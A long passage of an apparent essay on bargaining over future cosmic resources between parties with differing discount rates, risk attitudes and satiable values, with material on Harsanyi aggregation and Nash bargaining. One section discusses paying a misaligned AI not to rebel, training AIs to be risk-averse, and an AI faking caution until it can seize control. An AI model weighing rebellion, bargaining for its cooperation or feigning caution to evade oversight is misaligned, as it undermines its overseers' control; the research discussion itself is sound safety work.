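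Both have a point, and the worked example shows roughly where trade breaks down. Suppose the mundane party loses c units of value if the exotic party uses all the far resources, and half as much if it uses half of them. Moving from an equal split to full specialisation then changes the mundane party's value by 49.5 − c/2, so it still gains as long as c is below 99. Distaste for what happens in other galaxies would therefore stop the trade only if the mundane party hated it almost as much as it valued everything near Earth. Somebody who expected those galaxies to fill with suffering might well feel that strongly, however far away they were.

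Distance does not help two groups that want the same planet. They can only look for a compromise on the planet itself, such as the one Tomasik imagines between animal welfarists and deep ecologists.

### Dividing by place or by date

The solar plant's owners have to divide by date because there is only one plant. With many galaxies, the parties could divide by date or by region. The mundane side could have everything for the first million years, say, and the exotic side everything afterwards, or each could have its own region from the start.

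Nardo prefers dividing resources by place rather than by date. Under a division by date, people could raise families on Earth for a million years, and then their descendants and every sacred site would belong to a party with other plans for the matter. A division by place never expires. Regional boundaries are also simpler to administer, and governments have long experience with them.

How much this matters depends on why the mundane party cares about the near future. If it discounts at 5% a year, what happens after a million years has practically no weight, and it loses nothing by its own standards when the future is divided by date. But people who want Earth to remain a home for their descendants want a small thing to last forever. Nardo calls such values longtermist "in some sense" even though more resources would not satisfy them better. For these people, a takeover after a million years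 would destroy most of what they wanted, whereas leaving them a galaxy permanently would take only about one 20-billionth of the exotic side's resources. A long wait is also bad for the exotic side, because galaxies keep passing out of reach.

Dividing resources by place would still leave the two sides as neighbours. Nardo proposes "firewalls" to stop information from flowing inwards from the outer shells. Otherwise, people in the inner shells might find it hard to care about ordinary concerns, or those in the outer shells might offer them trades or arguments that changed their values. But with firewalls, people in the inner shells would not know that others had better lives by most measures of welfare. Nardo acknowledges that this seems unjust and suggests moving people to an outer shell when they die, if they would endorse this on reflection. That would help with the difference in welfare,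 but they would still have lived under an arrangement that was hidden from them.

Not everyone with unusual wishes would want to live far away. Someone may want a mechanical body and a house in Rome, or an ordinary village life in another galaxy. When a commenter asked whether people who wanted to live forever would have to leave Earth, Nardo thought it plausible, but added that they could stay if their neighbours did not mind.

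### What a galaxy might cost

A rough estimate from 2026 gives some sense of how much of the near region a galaxy should trade for. It puts the price of an average galaxy, if anyone ever auctions them, at the equivalent of $250 to $25,000 invested in the stock market today.

The upper figure, $25,000, is the world's total assets, about $500 trillion, divided by 20 billion galaxies. Counting only assets that people can readily invest, about $260 trillion, gives $13,000. Both figures represent shares of the world's wealth, so at the upper price a galaxy would cost one 20-billionth of everything people owned at the time of the auction, however rich they had become. Somebody with today's average wealth of a little over $60,000 could afford two and a half galaxies at that price if their investments kept pace with everybody else's.

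The lower figure assumes that the galaxies together sell for 1% of world assets. If they sold for much less, a later government would probably call the auction unfair and reverse the sales. A simple model of demand gives the same price. If only linear parties wanted galaxies, and they spent all of their 1% share of the world's wealth, each galaxy would cost $250. So the price depends heavily on how much of the world's wealth belongs to people who want galaxies.

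The price of a galaxy should also depend on its distance. By the time a probe reached the outermost galaxies, the expansion of space would have cut them off from Earth. Buyers who wanted to keep exchanging ideas with the rest of civilisation would therefore pay more for closer galaxies.

A millionth of the reachable universe, which is 20,000 galaxies, would cost between $5 million and $500 million at these prices. That looks like a bargain for somebody with linear values, but buying it might still be a poor use of money today. One person who broadly agreed with the estimate thought altruists could find donations that do about 100 times as much good as saving to buy galaxies.

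Other readers doubted that an investor could keep the same share of the world's wealth for long enough. Fortunes need constant attention and tend to pass to their managers or to revolutionaries, and new wealth dilutes old wealth. Owners of capital also earn a return today because production depends on it, and very advanced technology might weaken their bargaining position. One reader countered that groups controlling more matter and energy would also have more military power, so ownership of physical resources would continue to matter. Even so, today's investor would need an unbroken chain of ownership from a share account to a galaxy, and no such chain has ever lasted even a few thousand years.

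If ownership does last, average wealth is a poor guide to who could buy. Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once AI and robots can do all work, almost everything will eventually belong to those who were richest at the transition, or their heirs, especially those who save most and invest for the long run. In their view, only strong redistribution, such as a steeply progressive global tax on capital, would prevent this. They note that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. Small investors also have little access to private companies, whose share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. In Patel's summary, the descendants of the most patient and sophisticated of today's AI investors would control all the galaxies.

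This is much like a larger-scale version of Becker's result, in which the most patient household ends up with all the capital. It would also remove much of the trade described here, because a family with no claim on distant galaxies could not trade one for security on Earth.

### The limit on trade between linear values

The gains are much smaller when both parties want every galaxy. Suppose two parties each own half of each of two kinds of resource. Each has linear values and prefers a different kind, which it values k times as much as the other. If each takes all of its preferred kind, the value of its holdings rises from (k + 1)/2 to k, a factor of 2k/(k + 1).

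| How much more each party values its preferred kind (k) | Gain from specialising |
|---|---|
| The same | 0% |
| 1.1 times | 5% |
| 2 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 82% |
| 100 times | 98% |

The gain stays below 100% however large k becomes. A linear party that owns half of everything already has half of the most value it could get, so trade can at most double that value. Linear parties that do not discount are likely to be near the top of the table, because their exchange rates barely differ.

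The gains from sharing galaxies instead of swapping them have the same upper limit. If one way of using a galaxy achieved 70% of what each party's favourite use would, then using every galaxy that way would give both parties 70% of their maximum instead of 50%. That 40% gain is larger than most swaps between such parties would produce. Sharing depends on finding a use that both parties rate highly, which is also the idea behind moral public goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that such a use can be found, because the most efficient way to produce value may be very specific on each view.

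Small parties can lose the most from this limit. With 1% of each resource, the exotic party could get nearly all the value it wanted if everyone else cared mainly about Earth. But if everyone else had linear values and also wanted the galaxies, it would end up with about the 1% it started with.

### Would satiable values stay satiable?

Introspection suggests that some wants are limited. Nardo imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger than anyone thought, and finds that the part of them that enjoys weekend parties feels no excitement. But people think about the universe abstractly, and Nardo admits that a concrete decision to give up part of it might feel different.

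Great wealth might bring that decision closer, but self-interested wants are not always satiable. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone could want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more happy copies of themselves. Others might collect galaxies as people now collect coins. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill take this as a weak sign that greater wealth will not by itself turn most spending towards altruism. It is weaker evidence about satiability, because the money billionaires keep may be going towards unlimited wants or simply accumulating.

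People with modest wants might still seek galaxies if they compete for status by owning more than their neighbours. Nardo gives two reasons not to worry much about this. First, people show status through the price of what they own rather than its size, and land near Earth would be far more expensive than a remote galaxy. Second, the contest wastes both sides' resources, so rivals would have reason to agree to limit it. For example, two rivals with a million galaxies each could both sell half and keep the same rank. The argument is less reassuring if people compete over size, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's example of rivals who each want more galaxy-sized works of art than the other. An agreement to limit the contest would then have to include every serious rival.

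Reflection could weaken people's preference for nearby resources or leave it intact. Superintelligent advisers might convince people that physics has no special "here" or "now". People might also come to care about AI minds and then want good lives for them everywhere. But somebody who wants to protect a shrine in Mecca gains nothing from a copy in another galaxy, and people may refuse to follow reflection wherever it leads. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of buying your partner a birthday present even though you suspect that, after many years of ethical reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger. They suspect that most people today would treat their own idealised views similarly, or reject the idea of idealising their views at all.

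Satiable values could also lose influence without anyone changing their mind. As in Becker's model, patient people could come to own most resources by saving more, and they may also have more children. Nardo cites Hanson's argument that competition will eventually favour those who plan furthest ahead. Delegation could have a similar effect much sooner. A person with modest wants who tells an AI system to make as much money as possible has put a linear agent in charge of their affairs, and that agent will not sell distant galaxies at a low price.

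These changes are a reason to bargain early, but the seller's values can still change after an early sale. If a majority sold the galaxies and later came to want them, it would also, under this division, be living on all the nearest resources.

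## Trade across risk: sure resources for uncertain ones

Anyone who buys a distant galaxy risks finding that somebody else already lives there. Astronomers see a galaxy a billion light years away as it was a billion years ago, and a probe launched today would take more than a billion years to reach it. A civilisation could settle the galaxy in the meantime without anyone on Earth knowing. Resources near Earth carry no such risk. So two parties that care equally about every place and every date can still trade if one minds risk more than the other.

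Suppose each party owns four galaxies for certain, plus a claim on a remote group of galaxies. Each claim has a 10% chance of yielding forty galaxies and otherwise yields nothing, so it is worth four on average. One party is risk-neutral. The other values its holdings at the square root of the number of galaxies, so it needs four times as many to be twice as well off. If the risk-averse party keeps its claim, its expected value is:

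0.9 × √4 + 0.1 × √44 ≈ 2.46

A certain 6.07 galaxies would give it the same value. It already has four, so it would sell the claim for anything above about 2.07 certain galaxies. The risk-neutral party would pay up to 4. At a price of 3, both gain:

| | Risk-averse party | Risk-neutral party |
|---|---|---|
| Holds before the sale | 4 certain, 1 claim | 4 certain, 1 claim |
| Worth to it, in certain galaxies | 6.07 | 8 |
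| Holds after the sale | 7 certain | 1 certain, 2 claims |
| Worth to it, in certain galaxies | 7 | 9 |

The parties would bargain over a price between 2.07 and 4, and a party's caution can reduce its share of the gain. A more cautious seller, with logarithmic utility, would accept anything above 1.08. An agent with increasing returns, like the one Tomasik imagines, would offer more than 4 if it had enough resources.

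Two equally cautious parties can also gain by pooling their uncertain claims. If both have square-root utility and each swaps half of its claim for half of the other's, each has a 19% chance of getting something instead of a 10% chance of getting forty galaxies. Each then values its holdings as much as 6.60 certain galaxies, up from 6.07. But this assumes that the claims succeed or fail independently. In the model of expanding alien civilisations that Nardo cites, humanity ends up with at most 30 million of the 20 billion galaxies, so at least 99.8% of claims on randomly chosen galaxies would fail. Cautious parties can do little to insure one another against that model being right, because nearly all of them would lose at once.

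### Who should carry the risk

Insurers face a similar problem when they trade parts of their risks with one another. Borch (1962), in *Equilibrium in a Reinsurance Market*, showed that such a market can have a price for uncertainty that balances supply and demand. But if every insurer takes this price as given, the outcome is not in general Pareto-efficient, and Borch concluded that the insurers have to negotiate. Hara and Kuzmics (2004), in *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, note that markets do reach efficient outcomes when they are complete, meaning people can trade claims on every possible outcome.

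Gollier and Zeckhauser's condition for efficient sharing across years also applies across possible outcomes. In each outcome, an extra galaxy must add the same amount to the weighted total whichever party receives it. What each party ends up with therefore depends only on the total available in that outcome, not on whose claim yielded resources.

Robert Wilson worked out how much of the risk each party should take in a 1968 paper on syndicates, groups that share an uncertain payoff. His answer depends on each party's risk tolerance. Smith (2004), in *Risk Sharing, Fiduciary Duty, and Corporate Risk Attitudes*, gives a rule of thumb for measuring it: find the sum for which a person would only just accept a coin toss that either wins that sum or loses half of it. In Wilson's result, as Hara and Kuzmics restate it, a party's share of any small change in the total is:

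its own risk tolerance / the sum of everyone's risk tolerances

If one party has a risk tolerance of 30 galaxies and another has 10, the first takes three-quarters of each small gain or loss. A risk-neutral party has unlimited tolerance, so it takes all the risk. The others hold the same amount whatever happens, which is why the seller in the example ends up with exactly seven galaxies.

A risk-neutral buyer can still run out of certain galaxies to trade. At a rate of three per claim, its four are enough for only one claim. If cautious sellers far outnumber such buyers, competition among the sellers should push the rate down towards 2.07.

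Cautious people can add to the supply of buyers by acting as a group, because their risk tolerances add up. Someone with a risk tolerance of one galaxy at every level of wealth would give up only about 0.1 certain galaxies for the claim. A thousand such people sharing the claim equally would together give up to 3.93, almost as much as a risk-neutral party. Smith applies the same reasoning to companies and finds that large ones with reasonably diversified shareholders should accept much more risk than decision analysts usually recommend. An institution that buys distant galaxies on behalf of millions of people could likewise be close to risk-neutral even if all of them are cautious.

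### Whether cautious parties would sell almost everything

In Forethought's February 2026 essay on moral public goods, Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor suggest that people whose values have diminishing returns to resources may end up controlling few resources. Such people would be less willing than people with linear values to give up guaranteed resources near Earth for distant ones that might be occupied. Davidson and his coauthors therefore expect them to trade away most of what they have to people with linear values.

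The theory of risk sharing supports part of this. Suppose a party with logarithmic utility and one with square-root utility efficiently share an uncertain number of galaxies. Their deal gives them one each if there are only two. If there are 110, the logarithmic party gets 10. If there are 10,100, it gets 100, or about 1%. Hara and Kuzmics prove a more general result: as the total grows, the parties whose risk tolerance rises fastest with their wealth end up with nearly all of it.

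A cautious party gives up more on average when the gamble is larger. In the sale at 3 certain galaxies per claim, its share of the expected total falls only from 50% to 44%. But if each claim had a 10% chance of yielding 4,000 galaxies, the square-root party would accept about 62 certain galaxies for a claim worth 400 on average. If distant resources are both vast and doubtful, it seems fair to say that the cautious party gives up "most" of their expected value.

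But outcomes vary widely around the averages. In the original example, if the two claims are independent, there is an 81% chance that both fail, and the cautious party then owns seven of the eight galaxies that anyone has. It ends up with a small share only if the distant galaxies turn out to be free. Those futures also have the most resources, so linear parties would decide how to use most of what humanity could ever reach, even if they were poor in most possible futures.

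### Paying an AI system not to rebel

An AI that might be able to seize power also holds an uncertain claim, in this case on everything. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill work out what it would cost to buy that claim. Their example is a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, which thinks a rebellion would have a 50% chance of success. People offer to pay it for cooperating and let it spend the money as it likes, subject to some vetting.

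If the AI is risk-neutral, the payment has to exceed half of the universe's resources. Besides the cost, an AI with that much wealth might soon be able to take the rest, and it might never believe such an offer in the first place. Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend training AI systems to have something close to this utility function:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−α × w)

Here w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments, and α measures how risk-averse it is. Utility never rises above 1. With α = 0.01, the AI's first $394 brings it 98% of the way to that limit.

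Suppose the AI doubts people's word and sees only a 51% chance that they will pay. It gets nothing if they break the promise, and nothing if it rebels and fails. A payment of x dollars is enough if:

0.51 × (1 − e^(−α × x)) > 0.50

which means that x must be more than ln(51) / α. With α = 0.01 that is $393.18, or about $394 after rounding up. With α = 0.000001 it is about $3.93 million, which Thornley and MacAskill give as $3.94 million. The same calculation for other levels of trust, still with a 50% chance of a successful rebellion, gives these prices:

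| Chance the AI gives to being paid | Price at α = 0.01 | Price at α = 0.000001 | Price for a risk-neutral AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | $393 | $3.93 million | 98% of everything |
| 60% | $179 | $1.79 million | 83% of everything |
| 75% | $110 | $1.10 million | 67% of everything |
| 90% | $81 | $0.81 million | 56% of everything |

These are one-off sums. For an AI that discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 equals a wage of about 10 cents a day, and $3.94 million equals about $1,000 a day. Thornley and MacAskill expect a day of superintelligent work to be worth much more than $1,000. They recommend paying well above the minimum, partly in case people have misjudged the AI's caution and partly because the AI may deserve moral consideration.

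The AI would accept such a small payment only because its utility has a ceiling. An AI with square-root utility is also risk-averse, but it would want a quarter of the universe to give up a 50% chance of all of it, even if it trusted people completely. With Thornley and MacAskill's function, wealth also does not change the AI's attitude to a gamble, so paying the AI does not make it more willing to take risks. With most other kinds of risk aversion, including the square-root kind, an AI becomes more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

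Too much caution causes a different problem, because the AI may prefer a small, likely gain from stealing to a larger, less certain gain from cooperating. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. With risk aversion of α = 0.01 it cooperates, but with α above about 0.07 it steals. Developers can set α far below that level. At α = 0.000001 the AI is close to risk-neutral about a gamble over $1,000, yet people could still afford to pay it to give up its chance of taking over.

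### When no payment is enough

Once the AI thinks a successful rebellion is at least as likely as payment, no sum will persuade it, because even an unlimited payment cannot raise its utility above 1. Thornley and MacAskill accept that an extremely powerful AI might be almost sure of success. They hope to make deals with weaker systems first, including the same AI earlier in its training, when it would have to worry that an apparent opportunity to rebel was a test or that monitors were watching. Those systems could reveal their real goals or help to align their successors. The proposal is therefore more useful while AI systems are dangerous but can still fail than as a permanent settlement.

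Doubt about payment can also stop a deal. Developers control nearly everything an AI sees and may make it fake offers, so it has reason to distrust real ones. Small payments help because people can build a long record of making them, although keeping promises to AI systems over long periods raises further problems. If people earn the AI's trust, its caution also protects them from rival bidders. An AI that sees a 51% chance of getting $394 from them would turn down an outsider's offer of the whole universe if it saw only a 50% chance that the outsider would deliver.

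The proposal also depends on training actually making the AI risk-averse. Developers can safely offer real gambles only when the stakes are low, but they need the resulting caution to hold when the AI has a chance to take over the world. An AI that already had ambitious goals could fake caution until that chance came. Thornley and MacAskill are cautiously optimistic because risk aversion is simple to reward correctly and many different degrees of it would work. Risk aversion also leaves room for error in the AI's goals. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, is tolerable if a few dollars' worth nearly satisfies it.

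Early experiments are encouraging but fall well short of a safeguard. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to choose cautiously when the stakes were low, then tested it on hypothetical choices with astronomically high stakes. The model chose the safe, cooperative option about 2% of the time before training and about 70% of the time after training with the best methods. That is still too low to trust the model with a real opportunity to rebel, and Zhang and colleagues do not yet consider the method a reliable failsafe.

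In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described a risk-averse character and trained four models, with 9 to 31 billion parameters, to behave like it. On standard test questions, the two Gemma models nearly matched copies given the description in their prompts, while the two Qwen models improved much less. When the researchers changed the form of the questions, the best character-trained Qwen versions made the intended choice at least 90% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained on worked examples. On Gemma, training on worked examples did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, refusing gambles worth taking under the target utility function.

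The training also made all four models favour quick rewards more in questionnaires, which was the largest consistent unintended change that Dhoot and colleagues found. If this carried over to real choices, it would make delayed payment more expensive, and people may need to delay payment for work they cannot yet evaluate, such as AI safety research. For an AI that discounts at 10% a year, $393 now is worth about as much as $633 in five years. At 30%, the equivalent is about $1,460.

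## Merging values into one goal, and why bargaining is proposed instead

In all the deals so far, the parties keep their separate aims and exchange resources or claims. They could instead appoint a single planner, human or AI, and give it one goal that combines their values. Economists call this aggregation. The planner gives each party a weight, multiplies the party's utility (a number for how good an outcome is by that party's own values) by the weight, and picks the outcome with the largest total:

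total = weight₁ × utility₁ + weight₂ × utility₂

If both weights are positive, the result is Pareto-efficient, because any change that helped one party without hurting the other would raise the total. The planner therefore captures the gains from trade without bargaining.

### Why add utilities

The best-known argument for adding comes from the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that a planner who meets a few conditions has to maximise a weighted sum. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, restate the theorem in a form with three main assumptions:

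- Each party follows expected utility theory. It can give every outcome a number, and it prefers whichever gamble has the highest average.
- The planner follows expected utility theory too.
- If every party finds one gamble at least as good as another, so does the planner. If some party also finds it strictly better, the planner prefers it.

The theorem also takes for granted that everyone agrees on the probabilities.

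Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, illustrate the result with an example about fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. In one coin toss, both get the fruit they like on heads and coconuts on tails. In another, Ann gets an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, while Ann gets a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like in either toss, so both are indifferent between the tosses, and the planner must be too. If the planner values two coconuts at zero, the value of pleasing both people must equal the value of pleasing only Ann plus the value of pleasing only Bob.

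Someone who cares about equality may object that the original toss is better because it always treats Ann and Bob alike, but they then have to reject one of the assumptions. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite critics who apply the third assumption only when outcomes are certain, and others who reject part of expected utility theory.

Harsanyi's theorem can seem to prove that an AI system meant to serve everyone must merge everyone's values into one goal. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* makes this argument about coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build AI that does what humanity would want after much more thought. Under Harsanyi's assumptions, any other rule can lead the AI to a choice that is worse for everyone.

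### The weights depend on the units

The theorem does not determine the weights. In expected utility theory, multiplying all of a party's utilities by ten does not change how that party ranks gambles, but it gives the party ten times the weight when a planner adds up everyone's utilities.

In the solar plant example, who gets the energy depends on the units used to measure each party's values. Suppose the planner counts a unit of energy today as 1 for each party. A unit in year t then adds e^(−0.05 × t) to the total if the impatient party receives it and e^(−0.01 × t) if the patient party does. The patient party's number is larger from the first day onwards, so the planner gives that party all the energy.

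Suppose instead that the planner scales each party's utility so that having all the energy forever is worth 1. The whole stream was worth 20 to the impatient party and 100 to the patient one, so scaling multiplies the impatient party's relative weight by five. In general, if its weight is k times the patient party's on the unscaled numbers, the handover comes after:

ln(k) / 0.04 years

With k = 5 that is about 40 years.

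| What the planner counts as 1 for each party | Handover after | Impatient party's share of its maximum | Patient party's share of its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit of energy today | No time at all | 0 | 1.00 |
| All the energy in the first century | 29 years | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| All the energy forever | 40 years | 0.86 | 0.67 |

Karni and Weymark defend the kind of scaling in the last row, in which each party's best possible outcome counts as 1 and its worst as 0. They add an assumption of impartiality, which says that if two people disagree equally strongly about a pair of options and nobody else has a preference, the planner should be indifferent. Together, the scaling and this assumption imply that everyone gets equal weight. But they measure how strongly people feel on the same 0-to-1 scale, and they acknowledge that this is an ethical judgement. It treats everyone as having the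 same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

Neither side has to accept that judgement. The patient party could object that scaling discards most of what it cares about, because the plant's future matters five times as much to it as to the other party. The impatient party could reply that its numbers are small only because it discounts, which is no reason to ignore it. The scale also depends on which outcomes are possible. If the plant were going to close after a century, the 0-to-1 scale would move the handover from year 40 to year 29, even though neither party's view of any year before the closure had changed.

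### The planner who never hands over

Suppose both parties accept equal weights on the scaled utilities, and the planner gives the impatient party the first 40 years. In year 40 the planner reviews the plan and applies the same rule to the years ahead. Both parties discount from that day as they did at the beginning, so the rule gives the impatient party another 40 years. The same thing happens in year 80 and at every later review, so the planner never hands over to the patient party.

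The patient party expected 0.67 of its maximum and gets nothing. This is a poor result even by the planner's own standard, because giving everything to the impatient party yields a total of 1, compared with 1.53 under the original plan, and is no better than an equal split every year. With logarithmic utility the failure is milder. A planner who starts afresh every year keeps the impatient party at its opening share of 83% forever, instead of letting that share fall.

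Jackson and Yariv (2011) showed in *Collective Dynamic Choice* that the problem is general. They considered groups whose members discount at different constant rates and must choose a single stream of benefits for everyone. They proved that if a rule ranks one stream above another whenever every member does, it is either dictatorial, meaning it follows one member's discount rate and ignores members with other rates, or inconsistent over time. The published version (2015) reports that voting also fails, because without a dictator a group can prefer plan B to plan A, plan C to plan B, and plan A to plan C.

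The obvious compromise is a planner who always discounts at a rate in between, such as 3%. This planner would be consistent, but would sometimes overrule both parties at once. Consider a project that gives each of them 1 unit of benefit now, costs each 10 units in year 50 and gives each 16 units in year 100:

| | Benefit now | Cost in year 50 | Benefit in year 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient party (5%) | 1 | −0.82 | 0.11 | 0.29 |
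| Patient party (1%) | 1 | −6.07 | 5.89 | 0.82 |
| Planner (3%) | 1 | −2.23 | 0.80 | −0.43 |

Both parties want the project, but the planner rejects it. The impatient party wants it for the immediate benefit and the patient party for the benefit in a century, but at a 3% discount rate the cost in between outweighs both benefits. Jackson and Yariv use the same pattern of gain, loss and gain in their proof to rule out every intermediate rate.

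### Keeping to the original weights

The planner on the solar plant can avoid the endless postponement by remembering when the plan began. Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, argue that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency combines two requirements. The planner must never overturn an earlier plan, and must judge the years ahead in the same way whatever the date. A planner who gives up the second requirement can meet the first without making one person a dictator.

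Millner and Heal show that, for a planner who adds utilities, this works only if each party's weight shrinks at that party's discount rate. By year 40, the weight on the scaled utilities has fallen to e^(−2) of its original level for the impatient party and e^(−0.4) for the patient party, so the patient party now counts about five times as much.

| Year of review | Patient party's weight relative to the impatient party's | Years left, original weights kept | Years left, weights reset to equal |
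|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 20 | 40 |
| 40 | 5 | 0 | 40 |

*On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) extends this to a group that also saves and invests, and finds that the shifting weights result from seeking an efficient plan.

Whether people would want a planner to keep the original weights may depend on who is around later. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60 and split it equally. Ten years later, Ada has spent far more of her half. A planner who looked only at the years ahead would give some of Bertha's savings to Ada. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed the money she spent. They also describe a country that discovers a huge oil deposit, where each generation decides how much to extract. In that case, they think it more realistic that the people alive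 at the time will weigh their own opinions afresh. A handover in year 40 resembles both cases, because the institutions that signed the deal may still exist, but many of the people running them will be new.

Jackson and Yariv asked laboratory participants to choose for groups whose members discounted the future differently. Three-quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present, and fewer than 2% were consistent. But Millner and Heal point out that these participants made one-off choices and never had to decide whether to stick to a plan, so the experiment does not show that they would have abandoned one.

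### One reward function for several time horizons

The same problem arises when designers try to put several parties' aims into one AI system. Many AI systems learn from a reward function, which scores each action. In the standard "Markovian" kind, the score depends only on the current situation and action, not on what happened before. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proved that no Markovian reward function can in general combine objectives with different discount rates. The proof assumes that the combined preferences follow expected utility theory, stay consistent over time, give every objective some influence, and rank two options equally whenever every objective does.

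Pitis illustrates the difficulty with an agent that values both work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 today, and each day of delay reduces its value by 10%. Playing forever is worth 1.00 in total, working forever 3.00, and playing for one day before working forever 3.20, which is the best plan. So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow. The next day it faces the same choice and plays again, so it ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the three plans.

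In the solar plant example, if every year looks the same to the AI system, a standard reward function gives a delivery to a given party the same score in year 10 as in year 60. The system will therefore always favour the same party or have no preference about who gets the energy, and no choice of scores will make it switch the energy to another party in year 40. Pitis fixes this by adding one running number per objective to what the system observes and multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor at every step. The system can then track how far the weights have shifted, so it keeps to the plan.

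In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) found that an agent maximising the sum of the parties' discounted rewards needs no memory beyond a count of the steps taken so far. In their example, Alice and Bob each earn $3 million a year from a hotel. They can expand it at a one-time cost of $1 million each and earn $6 million each from the following year. A year's delay reduces the value of money by a third for Alice and by two-thirds for Bob, so Alice would expand at once and Bob never would. Waiting two years before expanding gives the largest discounted total, about $14.1 million. An agent that could not count the years would get at most about $13.7 million, even if it decided at random each year whether to expand. Bahmani and colleagues also show that the best plan always eventually follows the most patient party's preferences, with the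 others' preferences only breaking ties.

The drawback of keeping the original weights is that whoever set them decides for everyone who comes later. Pitis proposes a compromise, "historical discounting", in which the weights drift back towards their current starting values. In one example, the agent's preferences shift during the first ten steps towards enjoying occasional play. If the agent keeps 95% of the accumulated weights at each step, the first decision-maker gets 3.163 out of a possible 3.200, and the agent eventually adopts the new pattern of play.

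This compromise would not work for the solar plant, because the deal depends on the impatient party's relative weight falling by about 4% a year until it reaches a fifth. If the planner also moved the weights 2% of the way back to equality each year, the impatient party's weight would settle above a fifth, and the handover would never happen.

### Consent instead of comparison

Bargaining avoids the problem of units because it never adds one party's utility to another's. Each party compares a proposed deal with the disagreement point, using only its own values. Even if all the patient party's utilities were multiplied by 1,000, that party would still prefer any handover before year 69 to an equal split, and the impatient party would still prefer any handover after year 14. If a planner gave the patient party everything from the first day, the impatient party would lose its half of the plant,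 and it could refuse.

Merging values and bargaining often lead to the same outcomes. A planner using the unscaled numbers would also choose a handover after 30 years if the impatient party's weight were about 3.3 times the patient party's. Any ratio between about 1.7 and 16 produces a handover that both parties prefer to the equal split. A planner has to justify the ratio first, whereas in a bargain the parties agree on a deal and the ratio follows from it. For the same reason, some philosophers recommend bargaining for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right.

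Ignoring the units also discards information. In *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens, which Alice can exchange for a cent each and Bob for $10 million each. If they can divide only the tokens, the standard bargaining solutions give them 50 each. If Bob can also pay Alice, he can take all the tokens and give her half of the billion dollars. His offer shows how much more money the tokens are worth to him. But willingness to pay also depends on how much a party has, so a poor party's strongest wishes may count for very little.

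Aggregation has its clearest advantage over bargaining when a party has nothing to offer. If the patient party owned no part of the plant and could not interfere with it, the impatient party would have no reason to bargain and would keep the energy forever. A planner using equal weights on the scaled utilities would still give the energy to the patient party after 40 years. Animals and people not yet born are also unable to offer anything. Millner and Heal describe a planner for the oil deposit who counts the lifetime well-being of every citizen, including future ones. The living would have to set aside their own views about how much later generations matter to follow this planner. Bargaining can protect such groups only if one of the bargainers cares about them or has a duty to represent them.

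An efficient bargain also requires the parties to keep to its original terms, just as the planner must keep to the original weights. Suppose the solar plant's owners agree on a 30-year handover, but by year 30 the agreement no longer binds them and the default is again an equal split. They then face the same bargaining problem as on the first day, and the same procedure gives the impatient party another 30 years. A patient party that foresaw this would refuse to give up its half of the early energy, leaving both with the equal split. Jackson and Yariv note that bargaining procedures without a dictator may require commitment tools.

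## How bargaining theory splits the gains

Any handover between about year 14 and year 69 leaves both owners of the solar plant better off than an equal split, but self-interest alone does not determine the date within that range. If the impatient party could commit to accepting year 68 or no deal, the patient party would still do slightly better by agreeing. The patient party could likewise commit to year 15, and the impatient party would do slightly better by agreeing. Tomasik makes the same point about compromises between ideologies, where every division that both sides prefer to fighting is an equilibrium, because a side that answers a firm demand by asking for more only destroys the deal.

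### Nash's conditions

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, narrowed the range to one deal by listing conditions that a reasonable division should meet. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state them as four axioms:

- Scale invariance: measuring one party's utility in different units does not change the deal.
- Pareto efficiency: the deal leaves no gains from trade unused.
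- Symmetry: parties in interchangeable positions gain equally.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing options that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal.

Nash proved that only one rule meets all four, which is to choose the deal with the largest product of gains:

(utility₁ − disagreement utility₁) × (utility₂ − disagreement utility₂)

Rescaling one party's utilities multiplies every deal's product by the same number, so it doesn't change which deal has the largest product. Adding a constant to those utilities has no effect either, because the subtraction cancels it.

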